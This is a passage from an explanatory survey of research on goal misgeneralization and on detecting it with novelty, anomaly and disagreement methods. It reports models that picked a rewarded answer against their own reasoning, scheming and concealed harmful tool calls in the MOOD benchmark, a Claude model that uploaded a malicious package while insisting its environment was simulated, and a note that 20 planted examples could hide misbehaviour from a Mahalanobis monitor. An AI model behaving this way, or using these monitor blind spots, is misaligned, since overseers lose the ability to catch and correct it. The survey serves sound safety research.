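A newer experiment is much closer to CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them with reinforcement learning. Every reward was accurate, but the correct answer was always option A, so choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in a random position.

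Many of the models kept choosing A. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. A copy trained on the same questions with shuffled answers got about 67% right. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the problem, but size alone didn't prevent it, since Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning that Qwen2.5-3B wrote before each answer. On about 66% of the test questions, the reasoning supported the correct answer but Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option. A cruder check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave 19%. The true share is therefore uncertain, but either figure suggests that Qwen2.5-3B had kept some of its mathematical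 skill.

Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization in a language model. The definition from Shah and colleagues fits well for models such as Qwen2.5-3B, which almost stopped contradicting its own reasoning after 200 more training steps with shuffled answers. Other models recovered less fully. The researchers created the ambiguity on purpose, so the experiment shows that language models can fail this way but doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary training.

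This case would be very hard for a novelty detector. A test question whose answer is C has the same format as the training questions, and its wording and wrong options come from the same process. The only new feature is that the number beside A is wrong. A detector could detect that only by solving the problem, which would be checking the model's work rather than measuring novelty.

The model's choice also looks ordinary, since A was the rewarded choice on every training question. The unusual part is that the reasoning supports C but the final answer is A. A detector that scored the reasoning and the answer together might flag this mismatch, but one that scored only the question would not.

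### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test whether novelty detection helps with failures that developers did not foresee. Developers train safety classifiers on enormous collections of known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to an existing one. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use as tests. The underlying language models' original training data probably included similar material, but the guard models had no labelled examples of it.

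In four of the test sets, the prompts themselves are unusual:

- **Jailbreaks:** a user gets the assistant to comply with a harmful request by disguising it or using some other trick.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a software function exists, or that a failed call to one succeeded.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant makes a harmful call, such as sending private data to a third party, and conceals it.
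- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.

In the other three, the prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and only the assistant's response is unusual:

- **Scheming:** the assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test, and it changes its behaviour to serve a harmful long-term plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
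- **Controlling:** the assistant tries to direct what the user does.

The researchers combined the guard model with two novelty scores. One is the Mahalanobis distance introduced earlier, computed on the guard model's activations. The other is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They tuned a language model on safe conversations, then had it predict each new conversation one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

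$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Less predictable text scores higher.

The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the novelty score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they didn't need examples of the new failures to set it. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary safe conversations, for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

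| Test set | Unusual part | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Prompt | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Prompt | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Prompt | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Response | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Response | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
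| Controlling | Response | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published average also includes unsafe conversations of a familiar kind, and all three monitors caught about 91% of those. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, the monitors caught an average of about 31%, 38% and 39%. Novelty detection helped, but the best monitor missed about three in five of the unfamiliar failures.

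The size of the gain depends on the threshold and the model. With the threshold set so that at most 0.5% of ordinary safe conversations exceeded it, adding both novelty scores raised average recall from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. (At 1%, this comparison gives slightly lower figures than the main results.) Adding both scores made almost no difference with Gemma 2 27B, though Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained that model poorly. The result was much better with the Qwen models. A monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both novelty scores slightly outperformed a guard model with 32 billion parameters used alone.

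The Mahalanobis distance also worked well only on the tuned guard model's activations for the last token of the conversation. Using other tokens, or the same model before tuning, gave an average recall of 39% to 41%, barely better than the guard model alone. Feng and colleagues suggest that the last token works best because the guard model learns to make its safety judgement there. They compared these options on the same test sets as the main results, so the gain of six percentage points may be slightly overstated.

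Broader safety training helped with only some of the failures. A guard model based on Gemma 2 2B caught 70% of the scheming conversations after training on the other six kinds of failure, while guard models that each trained on just one of those six kinds caught 36% between them. For sycophancy, the model with broader training caught 43%, compared with 50% for the models trained on one kind.

### Ordinary prompts, unusual responses

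In the three sets with ordinary prompts, a detector that scored only the prompt would be useless. Write a conversation as a prompt u and a response v, and suppose that the score s(u) depends only on the prompt. If harmful and harmless conversations have the same distribution of prompts, then for any threshold t,

$$P(s(u)>t\mid\text{harmful})=P(s(u)>t\mid\text{harmless}).$$

Recall therefore equals the false positive rate. With the threshold used here, the detector would catch about 1% of the scheming, sycophantic and controlling conversations, however well it measured novelty. The figure might differ slightly if the mix of harmless prompts is not quite the same.

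Adding both novelty scores raised average recall on these three sets from about 57% to 67%. The gain came from scoring the assistant's response. Perplexity covers both sides of the conversation, and the last token's activations can reflect everything before it. Including the response is an advantage over the CoinRun detectors that scored only frames, because a sycophantic reply can be unusual even when the question is not.

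A drawback of scoring the response is that the system has to produce it first. A chatbot's developer can hold back a message until the monitor has finished. If the response includes a call to an outside tool, the developer has to hold back the call as well, because it could otherwise do harm before the monitor raises an alarm.

The response also has to look unusual, and perplexity is poor at detecting a few bad words in a long text. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. If five of the tokens have a probability of 0.001 instead, perplexity rises to only 4.6, because it averages over all 200 tokens. If 60 tokens have a probability of 0.05, as might happen in a long flattering reply, it rises to 6.5, even though each of those tokens is far less surprising than each of the five.

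Feng and colleagues found this pattern in individual conversations. In one, the assistant praised a user who claimed to have committed 13 murders, and many of its words had high perplexity. In another, the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a function that calculates mortgage payments. Very few tokens in that conversation had high perplexity, although the call was obviously wrong.

MOOD doesn't show how well these monitors would detect a wrong goal. Its test sets are collections of bad conversations, some from earlier datasets and some made for the benchmark, rather than records of one model that behaved well in training and then competently pursued a different goal. Some of the failures may also have causes other than goal misgeneralization. For example, a model can become sycophantic because users reward flattery, in which case the feedback was wrong.

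The monitors also use the activations of a guard model, not those of the assistant that wrote the response, so the score doesn't depend on whether the assistant's own features still distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal. But the guard model can lose distinctions in the same way, and Feng and colleagues use this to explain why many of the unfamiliar conversations had activations similar to the training data's.

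### Flagging Swahili and missing insecure code

Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms on 500 harmless Swahili conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of them, the guard model with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The Mahalanobis monitor caught only 1.8% of the insecure code.

One possible reason is that the monitor adds its two scores. If the guard model rates a conversation about code as very likely safe, its low score can cancel out a high novelty score. Giving the novelty detector its own threshold would avoid this but also add false alarms on ordinary conversations.

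Feng and colleagues argue that the Mahalanobis distance helps most with conversations whose activations are least like the training data. In a monitor built on Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary conversations mostly fell along a line from safe to unsafe. Conversations with tool calls or insecure code were far from that line and had the largest relative gains in recall, but their recall started near zero. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

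The researchers reduced the false alarms by adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The monitor then flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test set, and average recall on the unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

The formula for the Mahalanobis distance suggests why so few examples could be enough. Suppose that being in Swahili moves every conversation's activations by the same amount in the same direction, and that this adds a to the squared distance. If the designers add m such conversations to a reference set of n, the variance in that direction rises. Ignoring the small change in the average, the addition to the squared distance becomes

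$$\frac{a}{1+ma/n}.$$

For a = 10,000, n = 40,000 and m = 20, it falls to about 1,670. However large a was at first, the result can't exceed n/m, which is 2,000 here. (These values are illustrative.)

The calculation doesn't depend on the conversations being harmless, so 20 conversations containing the same kind of undetected misbehaviour could hide later cases just as well.

### Models with two ways of answering

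Another approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, tries to detect when a language model uses an unusual internal process to reach its answer. It could in principle catch a wrong goal behind an ordinary-looking answer, because the detector scores the model's activations and not just its text.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models trained to answer in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In one task, the model had to say whether a sum was right, and Bob's rule accepted a sum only if the first digit of the total was one too high. The researchers trained 96 of these models, using eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

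The researchers fitted the detector only to easy questions with Alice's name. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict whether the model would call a statement true. They combined the probes' outputs for each prompt into one list and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the lists for the easy questions. On hard questions, the best versions of the detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was close to perfect for most tasks where the model had clearly learned to behave differently for the two names.

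The detectors may have succeeded just by responding to an unfamiliar name, since every normal prompt contained Alice and every abnormal one contained Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore trained models to answer correctly for 16 names and follow the faulty rule for 16 others. They fitted the detectors to prompts with four of the "correct" names, then tested them on names from both groups that the detectors had not seen. With Mistral 7B, this made detection easier on only one task and often made it much harder.

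Results also varied greatly between models and tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried, for four tasks on which both models had learned the two ways of answering.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |

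On city populations, the detectors did well with one model and no better than guessing with the other. More elaborate methods didn't solve the problem. Scores based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many rarely active features, correlated almost perfectly with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance (r = 0.99).

The detectors also flagged prompts about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 when the rule's answer was right and 0.790 when it was wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag both cases, since the model may have reached a right answer in the wrong way. But it means the score responds to the context that triggers the faulty rule, whether or not the answer is wrong. A supervisor who cared only about wrong answers would count many of these alarms as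 false.

In an update on this work, EleutherAI, the research group behind it, reported that the distance between the two groups of activations explained the detectors' success well. The measure at layer i is

$$S_i=\frac{\lVert\mu_i^{\text{Alice}}-\mu_i^{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_i)},$$

where the two μ's are the average activations for each kind of prompt and Tr(Σᵢ) is the total variance of the activations. When S was below about 0.01, Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well.

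The separation between the model's outputs explained only about 9% of the variation in the separation between its activations (R² = 0.09), so a model can behave very differently in two contexts while its activations differ only slightly. EleutherAI noted that Llama still clearly followed the faulty rule on some tasks where detection failed, and concluded that important abnormal behaviour could develop without these methods reliably detecting it. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

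The researchers trained these models to give the wrong answers, so the models did not misgeneralize a goal. Bob's prompts were part of the model's training and were new only to the detector. The results are still relevant because they distinguish how much a model's behaviour changes from how much its activations change, and the two might also differ in a policy with a wrong goal.

### A change of year

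In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues made a small language model's behaviour depend on a single label, a year from 2024 to 2027 placed before multiple-choice science questions. They first trained the model to imitate a mixture of three policies. Each policy answered questions labelled up to its cut-off year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones, so all three refused questions labelled 2027.

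The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, first on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026. Each round mostly changed which policy the model followed. The 2024 policy accounted for 78% of responses at the start, the 2025 policy for 81% after the first round, and the 2026 policy for 96% after the second. Accuracy improved on questions labelled with the training year but stayed at 0% on those labelled 2027, even though only the label was different.

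In a simpler version with two labels, A and B, training on A raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B from 40% to zero. The questions were identical under both labels, so Barzdukas and colleagues argue that the model had not lost the ability to answer them. They built in the refusals deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training would produce them. They were interested in a model that behaves well on tasks from before its last update and badly on later ones, because regular retraining on recent tasks might never correct it.

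The study was about training, not detection, but the effect on a perplexity score is easy to estimate. Suppose a detector fitted to questions labelled 2026 gives that label a probability close to 1 and the label 2027 a probability of 0.001. In a 60-token prompt, changing the label from 2026 to 2027 would raise perplexity by about 12%, and two ordinary questions could easily differ by more than that. If the reference data included the refusals for 2027 from the first stage of training, the label would not be new to the detector.

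A rule that checked the year would catch all these prompts, but it would flag them just the same for a model that answers questions from any year correctly. It would also go off constantly once 2027 arrived.

### Ignoring signs of the real world

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Other copies of the model were much more likely to interpret individual pieces of the same evidence as signs of a real system when given them without the earlier context. Anthropic attributes the incidents to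 biased reasoning and recklessness, and does not call them goal misgeneralization in its summary. The summary includes results for several monitors but no novelty score. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably in later tests. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated.

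## Detecting disagreement between possible goals

A disagreement detector keeps several goals that fit the training data and raises an alarm when the policy's next move would be a mistake under at least one of them. New platforms or an unusual background don't raise its score unless they change which move is best. The hard part is finding the right goals to compare.

### Two goals in CoinRun

Suppose the designers keep two possible goals for a CoinRun agent, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end". On every training level, the same moves achieve both. The table compares the two goals on new levels.

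| Situation | Best move for "reach the coin" | Best move for "reach the right end" |
|---|---|---|
| New platforms and background, coin at the far right | Run right | Run right |
| Coin on the ground straight ahead | Run right | Run right |
| Coin on a ledge just ahead | Jump onto the ledge | Run right |
| Coin behind the character | Go back left | Run right |

In the second row, the coin is in an unusual place, but a policy that heads right still collects it, so there is nothing to flag. The detector is most useful in the third row, because it raises the alarm before the character passes the coin.

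Comparing moves alone would cause false alarms, since a hop on flat ground is a different move that makes almost no difference. A better score measures what a move costs. Let H be the set of goals, and let Q_R(s, a) be the most reward that the policy could still expect under goal R after taking action a in situation s. The score is

$$C(s,a)=\max_{R\in H}\Big[\max_{a'}Q_R(s,a')-Q_R(s,a)\Big],$$

the cost of the move under whichever goal it harms most.

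Mistakes that are hard to undo score highest. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. If the character can reach a coin on a ledge in five steps by jumping now, the coin is worth 9.51. If the character runs on for one more step and then needs seven steps to reach the coin, the coin is worth 9.32, and the score is the difference, 0.19. If that step takes the character over a drop it can't climb back up, it can no longer reach the coin, and the score is 9.51.

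If H contains the intended goal, the score is at least as large as the value the move loses under that goal. Any move that loses more value than the threshold therefore sets off the alarm, however familiar the frame looks, though a series of smaller mistakes could still go undetected. The policy's own goal doesn't have to be in H, so the alarm would also catch the mouse that ran to the corner even though its training data had ruled out that goal. This assumes accurate values of Q_R on new levels, which designers would usually have to estimate.

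Designers who already know both goals can train on misplaced coins, so the approach is more useful if software can find the goals itself.

### Training predictors to differ

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced DivDis, a method that does this for classifiers. In their example, a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. The method has three steps.

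1. **Agree on the training data.** A single network has several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels.
2. **Differ on new data.** The designers add unlabelled images from the new setting, such as cows in a desert. Training pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on them.
3. **Choose.** A person labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and the designers keep the head that got the most right.

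The first two steps minimize

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{label}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is each head's error on the training labels, and the second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the new images. The third stops a head from giving nearly every new image the same label.

Training minimizes the mutual information between the heads' answers instead of making them differ as often as possible, because a head that always contradicted another would use exactly the same features. With two equally common labels, mutual information is 1 bit whether the heads always agree or always differ, and it is zero only if their answers are statistically independent.

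Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the Waterbirds pictures with every training bird on its matching background, so bird and background predicted the label equally well. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained networks. Using labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither member had learned to rely on the bird.

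The third step sometimes requires no new labels. In another test, each input was a handwritten digit joined to a photograph, and either half could be used to predict the label. Heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. A person who knew which half mattered could choose between the heads by looking at the heat maps for a single training image.

Lee and colleagues used disagreement to choose a head, but it could also trigger an alarm. DivDis might also help with the problem of features that no longer encode the coin, because its second step rewards a head for using a cue that the others ignore, which pushes the shared network to keep that cue. However, unlike a novelty detector, the method needs unlabelled inputs from the new setting. If none of those inputs shows a cow on sand, training doesn't push the heads to separate animal from background.

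### ACE on CoinRun

The *CoinRun* paper applied this idea to a policy, using an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The researchers first trained an agent on ordinary levels and recorded which situations earned a reward. The agent then explored 50 levels where the coin was in a random place. It mostly moved right and received no rewards, and the researchers saved the first 50 time steps of each level.

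ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions. One gave high scores at the right end of a level and the other at the coin. The researchers describe how a person could look at one high-scoring image for each function and pick the coin, providing one bit of information. This choice is much clearer than deciding how to respond to a novelty alarm, because the two images show what is in doubt. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with misplaced coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

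They also trained a "prudent" version that maximized the average of the two functions and needed no human choice. The table shows how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with the human choice | 71.70% |

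The ordinary agent beat the random mix by less than 4 percentage points, and the ACE agent beat it by about 16. The ACE agent also went back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent stayed at the wall, but it missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper has no comparison agent that practised on the new kind of level with only the "right end" reward, so some of the ACE agent's gain may have come from the extra practice.

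Averaging the two functions works if one course of action can satisfy both, as in CoinRun, where a character at the right end of the level can still go back for the coin. If achieving one goal rules out the other, the average favours whichever goal is easier or more valuable.

This experiment shows that software can recover both goals from unlabelled frames, the step a disagreement detector most depends on. The researchers didn't use the two functions as an alarm, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmful or harmless levels such an alarm would flag. ACE also needed further training on frames from the new levels, which a detector wouldn't have had when it met the first level with a misplaced coin.

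### How often should the goals differ?

In 2023 ACE was proprietary, and the paper did not explain how it produced the two functions. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for classifiers, motivated partly by goal misgeneralization. It focuses on the mix rate, the share of new inputs on which the possible concepts give different answers.

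Earlier methods work best at particular mix rates. DivDis does best at 0.5, because independent heads with two equally common labels differ on half of all inputs. A similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) does best at 1, because it trains its models to differ as much as possible on new data. In CoinRun the rate would be far lower, since most frames don't show a coin and two sensible goals would usually lead to the same move.

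The newer ACE needs only a minimum mix rate. Suppose there are two heads, 1,000 unlabelled images and a minimum of 0.1. In each round, training picks the 50 images most likely to get a "no" from the first head and a "yes" from the second, and another 50 for the reverse. It makes the heads more confident in those answers and doesn't push them to differ on the rest. Training thus amplifies small accidental differences between the heads.

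Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets. With its minimum mix rate set to 0.1, ACE did best when the true mix rate was 0.1. With the minimum set to 0.5, it did best at true rates of 0.5 or more, but poorly at lower rates.

An alarm would give false positives if the minimum disagreement rate were set too high. If only 10 of the 1,000 images are ambiguous, a minimum of 0.1 pushes the heads to differ on 90 others. Daniels and colleagues report that the loss on held-out data can help identify the right rate without labels from the new setting.

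### Testing a batch for harmful change

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a detector based on disagreement. It tests whether a batch of new inputs differs from the training data in a way that could make a classifier unreliable. The method assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes.

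The Detectron trains a second classifier to give the right answers on the training data but disagree with the first classifier on the new batch. This is easy if the training data leave the answers for that batch open, but it should be hard to do without losing accuracy elsewhere if the training data determine those answers.

To give the training data priority, each disagreement on a batch of m inputs gets a weight of 1/(m + 1). With 50 inputs, disagreeing with the first classifier on all of them counts slightly less than one correct training answer. Up to four more classifiers are then trained to disagree with the first on the inputs where none has disagreed yet. The final statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed. The researchers ran the same procedure on 100 unseen batches from the original distribution and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the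 results.

The table shows how often three methods flagged a harmful change, at a false positive rate of 5%. CIFAR-10.1 contains newly collected photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% |
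| Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance, although classifiers make significantly more mistakes on these photographs than on the original CIFAR-10 test set. The Detectron seemed to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong, since accuracy on the remaining images went up when Ginsberg and colleagues removed the ones on which the classifiers disagreed.

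The Detectron tests each batch as a whole, so it can't stop a policy at a particular frame. It also needs the labelled training data during use and has to train new classifiers for every batch. If this training goes on for too long, the classifiers learn to disagree with the original classifier even on ordinary inputs, and disagreement no longer indicates that a batch is unusual.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called D3M that, once deployed, needs no training data or further training. It does need a batch of new inputs and a classifier with a specially trained last layer, which gives a probability distribution over possible outputs. D3M draws many sets of predictions for the batch from this distribution and finds the set that differs most from the average prediction. If that set differs more than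 nearly all the sets found this way on batches of familiar data, D3M raises an alarm.

With 50 inputs, D3M flagged 74% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and 99% of the Camelyon17 ones. The comparison with the Detectron probably favours D3M slightly, because D3M had a false positive rate of up to 10%, while the Detectron's figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at a 5% rate. D3M also raised few false alarms on hospital records that changed over time with little effect on the model's accuracy. The researchers had trained that model on records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then monitored it on later records.

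Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled predictions mostly agree with the average because only the last layer varies. They add randomness to the predicted labels to increase the variety. This might not help with a CoinRun policy. If the earlier layers have discarded the information about the coin, no last layer can recover it, and the added randomness only makes the predictions noisier.

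### Missing goals and irrelevant disagreements

A disagreement detector can fail when the intended goal isn't among the goals it compares. For example, a detector that compared only the goals of the CoinRun actor and critic would not react to a misplaced coin, since neither goal involves the coin. It would react if the wall became permeable, which is harmless.

Adding more candidate hypotheses doesn't reliably solve this. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that the success of methods like DivDis depends on both the unlabelled data and the learning algorithm. The best algorithm varied with the unlabelled data, and using the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of hypotheses did not remove these problems in practice.

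Ordinary ensembles need less computation, but their members tend to make the same choice. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a shared bias towards simple functions. *DADAgger* (2023) describes an imitation learner that queries an expert only in states where an ensemble of policies disagrees most. To save computation, it simulates the ensemble by running each input through one network several times, with some units randomly switched off each time. This may reveal uncertainty about how to act, but all these versions come from a policy that has learned a single goal.

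The evidence from policies is mixed. In Maze II, policies that differed only in their random seed often chose different objects, so disagreement within an ordinary ensemble might have helped flag the problem there. In the follow-up tests on CoinRun, an ensemble method did no better than choosing at random which levels to hand over. Ordinary training on CoinRun favours running right so strongly that the policies in an ensemble would probably all run past the coin.

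Another way to find alternatives is to add layers that rescale a trained network's features, then search for settings that keep the network's accuracy but change its predictions. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find several such variants of image classifiers without retraining them. The method could make an ensemble more varied with little compute, though rescaling can't restore information that the network has already discarded.

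A detector can also compare too many possible goals. If these include enough strange goals that happen to fit the training data, it will flag nearly every new level, as an overly sensitive novelty detector would. Daniels and colleagues try to avoid artificial goals by training the heads to be confident where they differ. This pushes the boundaries between answers into regions with few inputs, where they assume the boundaries of human concepts also lie. This assumption is plausible for birds and backgrounds, but nobody has shown that it holds for a policy's goals.

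The computation required also limits the size of the set. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that training models to disagree on supplied examples takes a lot of computation. Policies would require even more, because the detector has to find both the goals and good moves for each one.

### What the impossibility result rules out

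In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback in training can't always determine which goal an agent learns. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals U and Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution σ:

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E_\sigma^\pi[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E_\sigma^\pi[\tilde U].$$

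Suppose that under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly on U. If a training method could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it may produce one that pursues Ũ under that distribution.

In CoinRun, better feedback on the training levels can't rule out an agent that always heads for the right end, because that agent already behaves perfectly on those levels.

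The theorem assumes that training doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training does favour some, as the consistent failure of CoinRun policies shows, and a different network or earlier training might favour the intended goal. The theorem shows that designers who rely only on behaviour in an ambiguous environment can't be certain of getting the intended goal, but it doesn't give the probability of getting a wrong one.

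This limits designers' ability to choose the right goal more than their ability to notice that more than one goal is possible. If they have both goals, they can work out the best moves for each on a new level and see where the moves differ, without any feedback. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will find both goals, but it doesn't rule it out. To choose between the goals, they need information from outside the training record, such as the single human choice in ACE or a label in DivDis.

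That information may be hard to get. Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in AI systems that answer questions people can't check. For example, developers might train a system to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. If every verdict in training is right, the goals "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" fit the training data equally well. They lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

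A disagreement detector could flag that code, but asking the engineer to settle the disagreement would favour the wrong goal. The flag would still be a reason to withhold trust or look for a better test. The problem is worse if the engineer made predictable mistakes during training. The researchers prove that an agent that does as well as possible on such feedback must learn to imitate the engineer. The intended goal, "report whether the code is correct", then no longer fits the training data, so a detector that keeps only goals that fit would discard it.

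### Predicting which goal a policy will learn

Designers may be able to narrow down the possible goals before deploying a policy. Brown and Young tested 108 maze policies, then trained more to bring the total to 298. Some of the added policies were trained with a second object present that earned no reward. They tested each of the 298 policies on all 276 pairs from 24 objects and built a model to predict a policy's choices from its training history alone.

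The model, which they call latent policy gradients, describes a policy with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It simulates how each stage of training changes these numbers. Let φ be a list of ones and zeros recording an object's features, and let S be a matrix describing how readily the network learns to value each feature. If the numbers start at zero and training runs to completion on a goal φ_g, the value of another object φ′ as a fraction of the goal's value is

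$$\frac{\varphi'^{\top}SS^{\top}\varphi_g}{\varphi_g^{\top}SS^{\top}\varphi_g}.$$

Suppose that S has an entry of 2 for each shape, 1 for each colour and 0 elsewhere. After training on a red cross, a black cross is worth 4/5 as much as the goal and a red ring 1/5. The model therefore predicts that the policy will usually choose the black cross over the red ring. (These entries are illustrative.)

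The researchers fitted one set of 57 parameters to all the policies. A version fitted only to policies with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of policies with two. Models that used only the last stage did worse, while one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model.

Such predictions could suggest goals for a disagreement detector, including goals left over from earlier training that aren't apparent in the latest training data. But they don't show when the policy will encounter an object that leads it away from the intended goal, so a detector would still have to check for such objects. Brown and Young also chose the features in advance and used one type of network, one kind of maze and one random seed for each training history. Their list of colours and shapes could not represent a goal such as "go to the right end".

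### Training against the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to prevent the failure instead. The ideal version of their regret-based training looks for a policy π that minimizes regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, under the worst possible distribution of levels Λ:

$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

If a policy can see the whole level, it can play every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any distribution of the same levels. This guarantee doesn't weaken when the levels that separate the goals are rare, as it would with ordinary training, because the worst distribution would concentrate on those levels.

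Practical methods approximate the worst distribution by storing levels with high regret and training on them more often. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. When the researchers computed the best possible return exactly, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. With no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some.

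Regret is harder to estimate when the best possible return is unknown. The usual estimate compares a policy's current return on a level with the best return seen there so far. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The levels that distinguish between the possible goals had few chests, so the policy rarely got a high return on them by chance, and the estimate understated how much better it could have done.

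These methods work only if designers can create the distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour on them. The remaining cases for a run-time detector are situations that the level generator can't produce, or for which designers haven't worked out the reward. At run time there may be no reward from which to calculate regret, so the disagreement score C uses a set of candidate goals instead. It can warn of a serious mistake only if one of those goals is close enough to the intended one.
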